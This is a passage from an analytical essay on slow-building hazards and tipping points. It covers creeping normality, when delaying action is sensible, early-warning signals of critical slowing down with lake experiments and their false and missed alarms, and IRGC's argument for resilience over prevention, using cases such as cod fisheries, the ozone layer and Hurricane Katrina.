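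Year-to-year fluctuations hide a gradual hazard as much as its slowness does. Suppose a fish stock declines by 2 per cent a year, while yearly measurements scatter around the trend by about 15 per cent in either direction. Someone who only compares this year with last will hardly ever notice the decline. Establishing it by the usual statistical standard, in which a trend must be at least twice its own margin of error, takes about 14 yearly surveys. By then the stock has lost 23 per cent.

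How healthy a cod catch looks depends on the year it is compared with. Someone who began work in the fishery in 1978, when the catch was about 140,000 tonnes, would have seen the 250,000 tonnes of the late 1980s as a strong recovery, while someone who remembered 1968 would have seen less than a third of that year's catch.

Creeping normality is broader than IRGC's point about trial and error, which applies only when results stay good until a tipping point. People can get used to results that steadily worsen, so the idea also covers slow harms that never lead to a critical transition. But it only explains why people fail to notice a harm. It does little to explain the asbestos and 1989 cod quota cases, where officials already had the evidence.

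The philosopher Karin Kuhlemann used the idea in *Complexity, Creeping Normalcy and Conceit* (2019) to explain why even people who study catastrophes pay uneven attention to them. She divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. A sexy risk, such as an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic, would strike suddenly and belongs to a recognisable field of expertise. An unsexy risk builds gradually, cuts across many disciplines and comes from what ordinary people do every day. Her main example is overpopulation, which she considers the most neglected risk.

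IRGC writes about people who run a system or depend on it, and Kuhlemann about people who choose what to study. If she is right, fewer researchers study slow hazards, and officials then have less evidence to respond to. Cooke summarised her distinction for readers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. He also argues that this movement and the forecasting communities around it think about risk narrowly and overlook what disaster researchers and safety scientists already know.

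Her leading example, overpopulation, also has another possible explanation. It received a great deal of attention in the 1960s and 1970s, and the growth rate of the world's population has since fallen by more than half, so some people who stopped worrying may have changed their minds because of the evidence. A lack of attention shows neglect only if the risk deserves more attention than it gets, which has to be established separately.

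### When waiting is sensible

One objection to IRGC's whole account is that delay is sometimes the right decision, particularly when acting is expensive, the danger is uncertain and better information is on its way. The 2009 report allows for this by listing doing nothing as a reasonable option in some circumstances and treating over-reaction as a failure too.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of preventing it and *D* the damage if nobody does. Acting now costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Suppose that waiting a few years would settle the question, but that if the danger is real, there is a probability *q* that the system passes its tipping point in the meantime and prevention comes too late. The expected cost of waiting is then

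*p* × [(1 − *q*) × *C* + *q* × *D*].

Suppose prevention costs 10 and the damage would be 200. If the danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, waiting has the lower expected cost as long as *q*, the chance that a real danger causes the damage before anyone acts, is below about 21 per cent. That limit falls to about 5 per cent if the danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and to about 0.6 per cent at 90 per cent. Waiting therefore makes sense while the evidence is weak, but soon stops making sense as evidence of the danger grows. This reasoning depends on an estimate of *q*, and IRGC holds that the timing of a sudden shift is hard to predict, so the people who decide to wait seldom know how large a risk they are taking.

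Whether institutions act on very distant harms also depends on how much weight people give to the future. IRGC describes the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over the discount rate for future losses from climate change. Stern's rate came to about 1.4 per cent a year (IRGC gives 0.1 per cent, which is only one component), while Nordhaus argued for 3 per cent or more. Preventing a loss of one million dollars a century from now justifies spending about 250,000 dollars today at 1.4 per cent, and about 52,000 at 3 per cent. A government that spends little on a remote hazard may therefore have taken full account of it but used a high discount rate. Critics can fairly object to that rate, but the disagreement is about values, and more monitoring would not resolve it.

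Waiting for more evidence turned out well in the case of saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In the 1970s three studies linked it to bladder cancer in rats that had eaten very large amounts. Canada banned it as a food additive. The American food regulator proposed to do the same, but after a public outcry Congress put the ban on hold to allow more research, and required a warning label in the meantime. The research found no consistent sign of extra cancer in people who used saccharin, and the way it caused tumours in rats probably did not apply to small human doses. In 2000 the United States removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens and dropped the label.

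Institutions do not always do too little about uncertain, long-term dangers. European rules on genetically modified crops became stricter even as evidence of the crops' safety accumulated. Joyce Tait, who wrote that case study for IRGC, attributes this largely to political pressure from advocacy groups. Her view of the rules is disputed, but they show that regulators will act against a danger nobody has yet observed if enough people demand it. Governments also agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before the science was complete.

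### Telling neglect from sensible delay

Since the two can look identical from outside, the useful evidence concerns how the people who wait behave in the meantime.

Anyone who is waiting for information before acting should be able to say in advance what they need to learn, by what date, and what result would lead them to act. They should also be funding research. Congress did roughly this with saccharin, when it delayed action for a stated purpose. The American emergency agency FEMA did not do this before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. Its staff had ranked a hurricane flooding the city among the most critical disasters the country could face, but the agency took five years to find money for a partial simulation, and even then could not afford to include an evacuation.

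If an institution was right to wait for more evidence, its decision should change when that evidence arrives. The Canadian government received a much lower estimate of the cod stock and still allowed nearly twice the recommended catch. British governments learned more about asbestos for a century, but the main obstacle to action was the cost to industry rather than a lack of knowledge. Institutions should also treat favourable and unfavourable evidence equally. An agency that raises a fishing quota after one favourable survey but requires several unfavourable ones before lowering it is protecting the fishery's income, even if it cites scientific uncertainty.

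High cost is a good reason to delay prevention only if the measures would cost a lot compared with the damage they avoid. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparation in the United States saved 15 dollars, so delay there is hard to defend on grounds of cost. Their figure is an average, however, and some individual projects may have been poor value.

None of this shows how often institutions neglect slow hazards, or whether they handle them worse than fast ones. IRGC picked most of its cases knowing how they had turned out, and a warning that officials rightly set aside rarely becomes a case study. A fair test would collect warnings as experts issue them, record how strong the evidence is at the time, and follow them all, including those that come to nothing. It would then compare responses to slow and fast hazards backed by equally strong evidence. If officials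 responded just as slowly to the fast ones, a hazard's gradual growth would explain very little of the delay, and the cause would be how institutions handle warnings generally.

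## Early-warning signals and whether they come in time

Whether to wait for more evidence about a slow hazard depends on how close the system is to its tipping point. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that many kinds of system recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point. If so, anyone with good enough measurements could tell that a tipping point was approaching without understanding the system in detail. IRGC discussed these early-warning signals in its 2013 concept note and its 2018 guidelines.

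### Critical slowing down

In the ball-and-cup picture, growing pressure makes the cup shallower, so a nudged ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues write that it occurs in every continuous model that approaches a tipping point of this kind, and typically starts far from that point.

A short equation shows how it works:

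d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *x*² + noise.

Here *x* is how far the system's level lies above the tipping point, and *a* is a safety margin that shrinks as the pressure grows. Without noise, *x* settles at √*a*, where *a* and *x*² cancel. They also cancel at −√*a*, the ridge, but that point is unstable. When *a* reaches zero, the two points meet, the hollow disappears, and *x* falls.

Suppose a small disturbance *y* moves the system off its resting state. Putting √*a* + *y* into the equation gives

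d*y*/d*t* = *a* − (√*a* + *y*)² = −2√*a*·*y* − *y*².

If *y* is small, *y*² is negligible, so the disturbance fades at the rate 2√*a*. This recovery rate falls as the margin shrinks and reaches zero at the tipping point.

Researchers can measure recovery by giving a system a small push, but this is rarely possible with a lake or an economy. Weather and other chance events push these systems all the time, though. When recovery is slow, the effects of successive pushes build up, and the system strays further from its resting state. Successive readings also become more strongly correlated. If the random pushes have strength σ², the variance (the average squared distance from the resting state) is σ² divided by twice the recovery rate, or σ²/(4√*a*). The correlation between two readings a time *t* apart is exp(−2√*a*·*t*), where 0 means that the first reading doesn't help predict the second and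 1 means that it predicts the second perfectly.

The table applies these formulas to a system whose level is 10 + *x*, with time measured in weeks and readings taken twice a week.

| Margin *a* | Level | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance, compared with the first row | Correlation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 1.2 days | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 2.4 days | 2 | 0.37 |
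| 0.25 | 10.5 | 4.9 days | 4 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 10.2 | 12.1 days | 10 | 0.82 |

The level drops by only 15 per cent, which would alarm only someone who knew that the tipping point was at 10, but the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.82. The ball-and-cup equation used earlier behaves similarly. Raising its pressure from 0 to 0.38 moved the state by just 0.37 but cut the recovery rate from 2 to about 0.19. Scheffer and colleagues got a similar result when they simulated a harvested fish or animal population. Closer to the tipping point, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 0.091 rather than 0.016, and the correlation was 0.90 rather than 0.76.

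They also describe two signs that do not come from slowing down. Fluctuations can become lopsided, because the system spends longer on the side nearest the ridge, where the slope is gentle. If the noise is strong, the system may also flicker between the two hollows before it settles in the new one.

All these signs require a lot of data. An estimate of variance from 50 independent readings has a typical error of about 20 per cent. The slowing that produces the signal also makes it harder to measure, because successive readings near the tipping point largely repeat one another. In the last row of the table, 50 readings carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the error grows to about 45 per cent. Collecting 50 readings takes about six months at two a week, but 50 years for a fishery surveyed once a year.

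### Two experiments on whole lakes

In 2009, the strongest evidence that real systems slow down in this way came from laboratory studies of lasers and nerve cells. Scheffer and colleagues left open whether systems as complex as ecosystems would also slow down.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested this by deliberately causing a shift in Peter Lake, in northern Michigan, where small plankton-eating fish dominated. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass, which eat other fish, and monitored a neighbouring lake where such predators already dominated. They expected that the small fish would become scarce and that their prey, the larger water fleas and other tiny animals, would multiply. These animals would then graze down the algae, and the numbers of both grazers and algae would swing up and down before settling.

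The food web changed much as the researchers expected, and the warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. The neighbouring lake had the same weather, so weather alone could not explain the signals. But the researchers were causing the shift, so they knew what was coming and could choose what to measure. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter cautioned that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring of a lake's chemistry, physical properties and living things, which may not be practical everywhere.

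Detecting a shift is useful only if someone can then stop it. In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) tested whether this could be done, using three lakes. They left one alone and gradually added nutrients to the other two, as runoff from farms or a town might, to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, the often toxic microbes commonly called blue-green algae. Before starting, they set limits for indicators such as variance and correlation. They planned to stop adding nutrients to one of the enriched lakes when its indicators exceeded those limits, and to keep enriching the other regardless.

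The warning came more than two weeks before a full bloom. The team stopped adding nutrients, and algal growth quickly fell to a level like that of the untouched lake, the University of Virginia reports. The third lake developed a large bloom. Without that lake for comparison, the result would have been hard to interpret, because if people heed a warning and prevent a shift, the warning later looks like a false alarm.

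This experiment is the best evidence that acting on a warning can work, though it treated only one lake. It is weaker evidence about critical transitions, because the algae could have declined when their food supply stopped whether they were about to enter a self-sustaining state or no such state existed. The researchers could also stop the supply of nutrients in a day, which no authority can do when fertiliser is already in the soil of a whole river basin. Pace said in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that it would be better to cut nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

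### How much time a warning leaves

How quickly people can reduce the pressure matters more than how sensitive the indicator is. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) showed this in *Turning back from the brink* with a computer model of a lake fishery. In the model, large fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the young of the large ones. Either kind can dominate and keep the other scarce, so the lake has two stable states.

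Anglers can push the lake towards the small fish by catching the large ones, and owners of lakeside houses can do so by clearing the shore, which removes the fallen trees where young fish hide. An authority can restrict angling within a season, but restoring the shelter takes decades because a tree has to grow before it can fall into the water.

Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that when angling caused the shift, cutting the catch could still prevent a permanent change ten years after the shift had begun. When shoreline clearance caused it, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift began. The indicators rose sharply only once the shift was under way, which was early enough to cut the catch but decades too late to restore the shoreline.

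The variance is proportional to 1/√*a*, so most of the rise happens just before the tipping point. Suppose the margin shrinks steadily from 4 to zero over 40 years. The variance doubles after 30 years, with ten years left. It reaches four times its original value with two and a half years left, and ten times with about five months left. An agency that needs five years to change course therefore has to act on roughly the doubling, when the evidence is still fairly weak.

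The equation also shows why acting after the tipping point sometimes works. If *a* falls to −0.04 and stays there, *x* takes about 16 weeks to pass through the place where the hollow used to be, because the forces on it are still weak. Restoring the margin early enough in that period can bring the system back. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that ecosystems can change slowly near a tipping point, so quick action may rescue one already moving to another state.

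Better indicators would help, and Biggs and her co-authors proposed one that compares slow fluctuations with fast ones. They also suggested defining a critical level at which managers must act, instead of waiting to detect a change. Pace and colleagues later did this with preset limits. IRGC's 2018 conclusion that signals of this type can give enough warning to avert a shift looks too optimistic. Harvard Forest (2009) describes work by Raphael Contamin and Aaron Ellison, who tested a related indicator on a standard lake model. It gave more than 20 years' warning, but under realistic management, intervention had to begin at least 25 to 40 years before the shift.

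One of IRGC's examples shows the value of being able to act fast. In January 2018, Cape Town was preparing for "Day Zero", when its taps would run dry, and IRGC cited the city as a place that had ignored years of warnings. Day Zero never came, because residents and farms cut their water use sharply over the following months and then the winter rains arrived. The city was lucky with the rain, and its warning came from falling reservoirs rather than from statistics. But people can reduce their water use within weeks, which is too little time to build a new reservoir.

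### Missed alarms

A system can also tip without slowing down first. Hastings and colleagues report that almost all existing warning methods assume that conditions change slowly and that the noise is small and well behaved. They list several other ways for a system to tip, including a single large shock such as an asteroid impact, though a method for detecting slow pressure should not be expected to predict such a shock.

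Chance is more troublesome because it can combine with slow pressure. As the hollow becomes shallower, an unlucky run of ordinary disturbances may carry the system over the ridge long before the hollow disappears. If the noise in the 40-year example has a strength of 0.5, then by a standard approximation the system will more likely than not have jumped by the time *a* falls to 0.75, over seven years before the tipping point. The variance will have only slightly more than doubled by then, so in a noisy system the large increases in the table's last two rows may never appear.

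A system can also tip because conditions change too fast, even if it would have survived the same change made more slowly. Hastings and colleagues give the example of the "compost bomb", in which peat soil warms so quickly that heat from decomposition builds up faster than it can escape. The equation can represent this if the resting state moves upward at a speed *c*. Relative to that moving state, the system behaves as if its margin were *a* − *c*. With *a* = 1, it keeps up with a movement of 0.9 a week but not with one of 1.1. If the movement starts abruptly, the earlier fluctuations are identical in the two cases, so analysing them cannot show which will end in collapse. Hastings and colleagues think the problem is highly relevant because the climate is now changing quickly compared with how fast ecosystems adjust.

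Even when a system slows down, the slowdown may not be visible in the variable being measured. In a system with many variables, one combination of them slows down most, and a variable that contributes little to that combination will show little change. IRGC reports that the usual indicators failed to detect known cases of desertification, where the extent of grass cover was more informative. It also reports that studies of marine ecosystems gave different answers depending on the measure. Hastings and colleagues describe newer methods that try to estimate the whole system's slowest recovery rate from data, and they call the first attempts very encouraging.

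### False alarms

Slower recovery does not always mean that a sudden collapse is near. Van Nes and Scheffer point out that a system with no second stable state can also recover more slowly before a change that merely makes it more sensitive to its surroundings. A signal can therefore show that a system is losing stability without establishing that the risk meets IRGC's definition, which requires a possible critical transition.

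Some apparent successes also come from the way researchers chose their cases. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the problem to a Californian trial of the 1960s. An expert calculated that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a suspect who matched it. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. Even if an innocent person is very unlikely to match, a person who matches may still be innocent, because a large city may contain several people who match.

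Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that normally stays near a stable size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed by chance. They then took the 500 readings before each collapse, as a researcher working with historical records would, and checked whether variance and correlation had been rising. In many of the collapsed populations, these measures rose much more strongly than in otherwise identical populations that survived.

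The signal appeared because a population with a strong tendency to return to its normal size can reach the threshold only through a quick run of chance declines. During such a run, each reading is a little lower than the last, which raises the correlation, and the readings stray unusually far from normal, which raises the variance. Forecasters could not have used the pattern, because most populations that start such a run recover. In a sequel, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings found that any unusually large swing can produce the same pattern, whether or not a collapse follows.

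This bias weakens the evidence from ancient climate shifts and past ecological collapses, which researchers often selected because a sudden change had occurred. The lake experiments avoid it because the researchers chose the lakes beforehand. A stricter statistical method, which tests for the specific pattern of an approaching tipping point rather than any rise in variance, did better in the simulations. It gave no false alarms for the 266 collapses, though Boettiger and Hastings warn that the bias can still affect it.

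Even a fairly accurate indicator will produce mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Imagine 1,000 lakes, ten of which are close to a tipping point. An indicator that detects eight of those ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the others will raise 107 alarms, of which 99 are false. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore about 7 per cent. That may still justify a cheap precaution, such as closer monitoring, but hardly closing a fishery.

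IRGC warns that a false alarm may prompt an intervention that itself causes a shift, and that a missed shift gives managers a false sense of control. It recommends using several indicators together and checking whether they agree. This helps if the indicators are wrong in different cases, but variance and correlation are often wrong in the same cases, as they were in the simulated collapses. A second type of evidence, such as grass cover or the age of the fish in a catch, is therefore more useful than a second statistic from the same data series.

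### Results from ordinary monitoring

Most managers can't run experiments and have to rely on routine monitoring records. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) tests the indicators on long-term plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes in these records were critical transitions, and most indicators predicted change no better than chance. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. This test is harder and more realistic than the experiments, and its results count strongly against relying on the standard indicators where only routine data are available.

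More than 800 papers on tipping points were published in 2025, up from about 360 in 2015. But Hastings and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that indicators of slowing down often fail to give reliable forecasts, and sometimes show nothing even during an abrupt transition. They think extending the theory to other kinds of tipping is perhaps the biggest challenge in this area. They also describe one clear warning that needs little mathematics. Before sea urchins strip an entire kelp forest, small bare patches appear in it, and divers can restore the forest by removing urchins and supporting the animals that eat them.

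### Lehman Brothers and signals that people act on

Financial markets have far more data than lakes do, but even there a warning may be recognized too late. Fisher discusses an indicator called information dissipation length, which Quax and colleagues applied in 2013 to the collapse of Lehman Brothers. It measures how far through a network one can still detect the influence of a single part's state. If that distance grows, banks or prices that used to move separately have begun to move together, and a local failure can spread further. The indicator increased before the bankruptcy, but according to Fisher this was clear only in retrospect.

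An analyst in the summer of 2008 would have had to choose this measure from many, decide how large an increase was dangerous, and know how often it had increased without a crash. The published result does not show how to do any of this, because it comes from studying one crash after it happened. It is a reasonable hypothesis about how financial networks fail, and it could be tested against later crises.

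Financial markets may not test early-warning signals fairly, because traders can read the research too. If a certain pattern reliably came before a crash, traders would start selling as soon as they saw it, or when they expected others to see it. Prices would then fall earlier, and the pattern before the next crash would be different. Fisher, citing Scheffer and colleagues, writes that a known warning sign becomes less effective in markets as people use it to make a profit. Algae do not react to research about them, which is one reason why the signals' success in lakes is a poor guide to what will work in an economy.

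Early selling could usefully deflate a bubble gradually, but it could also start the panic that the signal was supposed to predict. Unlike a lake manager, anyone who publishes a warning about a bank or a currency has to consider how the warning will affect the system as well as whether it is accurate.

### Fisher's later doubts

By 2018, seven years after his book on early-warning signs, Fisher thought the signs in economies, societies and ecosystems "usually became obvious only when it was too late". He also complained that policymakers are hard to persuade even when a signal is blindingly obvious to scientists, citing climate change as an example. In 2022, Fisher and Sandberg wrote that whole systems can change dramatically with little or no warning.

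His doubts fit the results for shoreline clearance and routine lake records, but they are too sweeping when people can remove the pressure quickly, since Pace and colleagues stopped a bloom with about two weeks' notice. For most of the slow hazards that concerned IRGC, such as the drying of the Aral Sea, the pressure comes from farms, buildings or jobs that people cannot give up in two weeks.

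## The argument for resilience over prevention

If warnings often come too late for anyone to relieve the pressure, a society may do better to prepare for a collapse than to try to avert it. IRGC drew this conclusion in 2013 and repeated it in its 2018 guidelines, where IRGC called resilient social and economic structures "the best and often only way to cope with risks in complex systems". It never set out the argument formally, but its publications supply four steps:

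1. Complex adaptive systems always contain the possibility of a critical transition.
2. Nobody can reliably foresee when a transition will come or how large it will be.
3. Societies therefore cannot rely on prevention.
4. Resilience is therefore the best defence, and often the only one.

The 2018 guidelines also contain a different argument for the same conclusion. They describe collapses as "often foreseeable" but "largely inevitable", and add that avoiding one is difficult unless people steer the entire system into another state. In this argument, the obstacle to prevention is a lack of control rather than of foresight.

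### Sandpiles and random networks

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published the sandpile model in 1987. In the model, a computer program drops grains one at a time onto random squares of a grid. A square that holds four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that go over the edge are lost. Once the grid has filled up, as many grains leave as arrive, on average. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, more than half of the new grains then cause no toppling, but the average is about 370 topplings per grain because a few grains, no different from the rest, set off enormous slides.

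The slow addition of grains is enough to bring the model to this state without any adjustment, which is why physicists call the process self-organised criticality. If power grids or economies work in the same way, their normal operation produces large failures. Ted Lewis, who ran the homeland security centre at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, made this case in a book named after Bak's sandpile, according to the school. Lewis thinks that electricity, water and internet networks break down mainly because their designers optimised them and left no room for minor disruptions. Bouchaud, in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics and Finance*, suggests that the mechanism could explain why small shocks cause large swings in markets. That remains a hypothesis, since other mechanisms also produce rare, very large events. Fisher himself calls the model idealised and doubts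 that it describes even real heaps, such as the waste tips of coal mines.

The model also gives less support to the case against prevention than it seems to. Slides are certain only as long as grains keep arriving. Stopping the supply would stop the slides, and continually removing grains from the fullest squares could keep the pile well below its critical state.

Fisher also refers to mathematical work by the ecologist Robert May. In 1972 May studied large networks with random links, in which each part would settle down by itself if left alone. Such a network is almost certain to be stable if

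σ√(*SC*) < 1,

where *S* is the number of parts, *C* the share of possible links that exist, and σ the typical strength of a link compared with each part's own tendency to settle. With 100 parts and a tenth of the possible links, σ has to stay below 0.32. With 400 parts it has to stay below 0.16. Growth and connection therefore make a random network more fragile. But real networks are not random, and Fisher accepts that living organisms stay stable for long periods because evolution has removed the unstable designs. May's condition also says nothing about whether a second stable state exists for the system to fall into. Some systems have only one, as the ball-and-cup equation showed, so the first step of the argument should read "often" instead of "always".

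### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls collapse inevitable may mean that some system will collapse, or that a particular system will. Suppose a country depends on 200 fisheries, aquifers, banks and other systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one collapse is 87 per cent within a year and practically 100 per cent within a decade. Yet any given system has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the decade.

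Now suppose that preventive measures halve each system's yearly risk. The measures do a great deal of good, because the expected number of collapses within the decade falls from about 19 to about 10, even though at least one collapse is still practically certain.

General theory supports only the claim that collapses will happen somewhere. Showing that a particular fishery is doomed would require evidence about that fishery, which might instead show that it can recover. North Sea herring, for example, recovered after regulators acted in the mid-1990s.

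Prevention is still worthwhile if the inevitability of collapse means only that every system collapses eventually. Cutting a system's yearly risk of collapse from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises its chance of surviving for 500 years from below 1 per cent to 61 per cent. Fire regulations are worthwhile for the same reason, even though most wooden buildings would burn down if they stood for long enough.

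IRGC's early use of the word "catastrophe" weakens the claim further. At the Venice workshop, the term included sudden changes for the better as well as for the worse, so a catastrophe in that sense could be inevitable without causing any loss.

### Prevention without a date

The evidence on early-warning signals largely supports IRGC's view that the timing of tipping points is hard to predict. How much this matters depends on the preventive measure. An evacuation has to be timed, but a ban on a harmful chemical helps whether the tipping point is five years away or fifty, provided the system has not already passed it. If anything, not knowing the date is a reason to impose such a ban sooner.

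Helm (2016), in *Managing Extraordinary Risks*, a paper for IRGC's first guide to resilience, noted that pre-emptive control depends on knowing beforehand that a risk exists. That rules out preventing dangers nobody has thought of, as AIDS was in the 1970s, but people can know that a danger exists without knowing when it will strike or how large it will be. Another IRGC contributor, Helbing, warned in *Systemic Risks* that intuition and past experience give people an illusion of control over economies and societies, but argued that the methods of complexity science can help them anticipate trouble.

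IRGC's stronger argument is that prevention can backfire. Higher dykes make people feel safe, so they build more houses on the flood plain, and the losses are greater if a dyke fails. The 2018 guidelines therefore recommend tackling a cause directly only where its link to the harm is easy to identify and other risks do not interfere much, and describe this approach as rarely suitable for complex systemic risks. So whether prevention works depends on how well people understand and control the cause of a particular risk, and cannot be inferred from the system's complexity alone.

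### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, is a complex global system that people damaged gradually and are now repairing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 governments recognised the problem in the Vienna Convention, and British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phasing out the chemicals, and every country has since ratified it.

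Ozone-depleting chemicals stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the level of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

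The size of the ozone hole varies too much with the weather for any one year to show whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) reports that the mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and notes that ozone concentrations stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s. The fall in ozone-depleting chemicals is therefore better evidence of recovery than either year's hole. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could still delay full recovery by up to ten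 years.

IRGC used the Montreal Protocol as an example of acting on early-warning signals before a harmful transition could occur. This is too generous, because the ozone hole had already appeared, and governments prevented much worse damage but not all of it. The signals were also a chemical theory and a measured loss of ozone, rather than the statistical signs of critical slowing down.

The Montreal Protocol nevertheless shows that people can prevent at least some gradual global hazards. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent a critical transition, because damage to the ozone layer does not sustain itself, and the ozone returns once the chemicals decline. The causes were also unusually easy to deal with, since a fairly small number of companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, so the treaty is a poor guide to how quickly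 governments could eliminate those emissions. Smaller cases such as the herring provide better evidence about actual tipping points.

### What resilience means

IRGC's guidelines bring together several definitions of resilience, which cover at least three abilities. The simplest is bouncing back, or restoring a system's functions quickly after a shock. Another is adapting, or adjusting gradually so that the system can carry on in changed conditions. The third, which IRGC calls transformation, is building a new system with new feedbacks to sustain it.

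A fishing town on a shrinking lake could use all three. Savings and spare boats would get it through a bad season. Salt-tolerant fish might keep the industry going for some years as the water grew saltier. But if the lake dried up, the town would survive only by finding other work. These abilities can compete for funding, because money spent on maintaining the boats can't be spent on retraining the crews. IRGC is unsure whether resilience includes transformation. It says in one place that transformation may be beyond conventional resilience strategies, and in another it lists "transformative resilience" among the qualities a company should build.

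Ecologists often use "resilience" in a sense closer to prevention, meaning a system's ability to absorb a disturbance and keep essentially the same structure and feedbacks. In the ball-and-cup picture, this corresponds to a deep hollow. IRGC also lists increasing a system's capacity to absorb changes under prevention. A fishery with fish of many ages is both more resilient and less likely to collapse, so its managers don't have to choose between resilience and prevention. The choice is between reducing the pressure, strengthening the system against it, and preparing for life after the system has changed.

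### The price of spare capacity

Resilience usually requires reserves, duplicate equipment or looser connections, which cost money even in years without a disaster. IRGC acknowledges that this conflicts with efficiency but thinks organisations can sometimes resolve the conflict. Its example is Walmart, which got food and water to the worst-hit parts of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina much faster than the federal emergency agency did.

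Walmart kept a permanent team of six to ten people to plan for disruptions and could expand it to 60. Fifty people were at work two days before the storm hit. The company moved generators to sites outside the area it expected to be hit hardest. Store managers could act without asking permission, and one who couldn't reach his superiors drove a bulldozer through his ruined store to recover undamaged goods for local people. In three weeks Walmart sent 2,500 truckloads of merchandise.

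A team of ten is cheap for a company of Walmart's size, so the case shows that some resilience costs little. But Walmart could draw on warehouses, lorries and staff across a country that Katrina had left mostly unharmed. If a whole food or banking system fails, there may be no undamaged part to provide help. Walmart's success in a regional shock is therefore weak evidence about the systemic collapses that IRGC had in mind.

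Choosing how much resilience to buy also requires prediction. Suppose a reserve costs 2 million dollars a year and would save 50 million in a disruption. It pays for itself if disruptions happen more often than once in 25 years. Someone still has to estimate that frequency, but the estimate is easier for a reserve that helps in many kinds of emergency than for a measure against a single threat, because it only requires knowing roughly how often any of those emergencies occurs.

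Resilience faces the same political problem as prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded relief spending but not preparation, and much disaster preparation is an investment in resilience. If short-sighted institutions neglect prevention, they will probably neglect reserves too.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Resilience cannot reverse some losses. The northern Aral Sea has fish again, but the Aral trout is extinct. Likewise, even a quick economic recovery from an epidemic does not bring back the people who died. Since IRGC defines catastrophe partly by loss of life, this limit applies to much of what it hoped to protect.

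The limits of resilience are most obvious for threats to humanity as a whole. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) finds a strong case for preventing nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation because of their likelihood and the scale of their consequences, even though it is unclear whether any of them could kill everyone. It also argues that a civilisation that deals with these threats will be better placed to respond to others. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a review of which regions could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, concludes that no place is resilient to all of them. Australia does best overall, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. The qualities that help also conflict with one another, and some that protect a region from the immediate impact may worsen the long-term consequences.

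Resilience can keep a recoverable disaster from becoming permanent. Seth Baum makes this case in *Resilience To Global Catastrophe*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper written for IRGC, and suggests that strengthening civilisation's ability to endure catastrophes without collapsing may reduce several global risks at once. Food reserves, for example, could help whether a volcanic eruption or a war caused a harvest to fail. But they must be in place before the loss becomes irreversible, so they don't justify accepting such a loss.

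### Harmful systems that resist change

A harmful state can be resilient too. In the ball-and-cup picture, damping feedback holds the ball in the worse hollow just as firmly. The irrigation economy that keeps the southern Aral Sea dry has survived decades of criticism and the break-up of the Soviet Union. Restoring the water would require making that economy less resilient or helping it change into something else.

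For the second volume of its *Resource Guide on Resilience*, published in 2018, IRGC asked contributors to discuss such drawbacks. The ecologist Simon Levin warned that resilience measures may prolong an undesirable arrangement that would otherwise give way to a better one. The editors tried to avoid the problem by writing about the capacity of a "normatively positive" system, one worth keeping, to recover. That is reasonable, but people first have to decide which system deserves protection, and cotton growers and fishing crews around the Aral Sea would have given different answers.

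### Who pays for resilience

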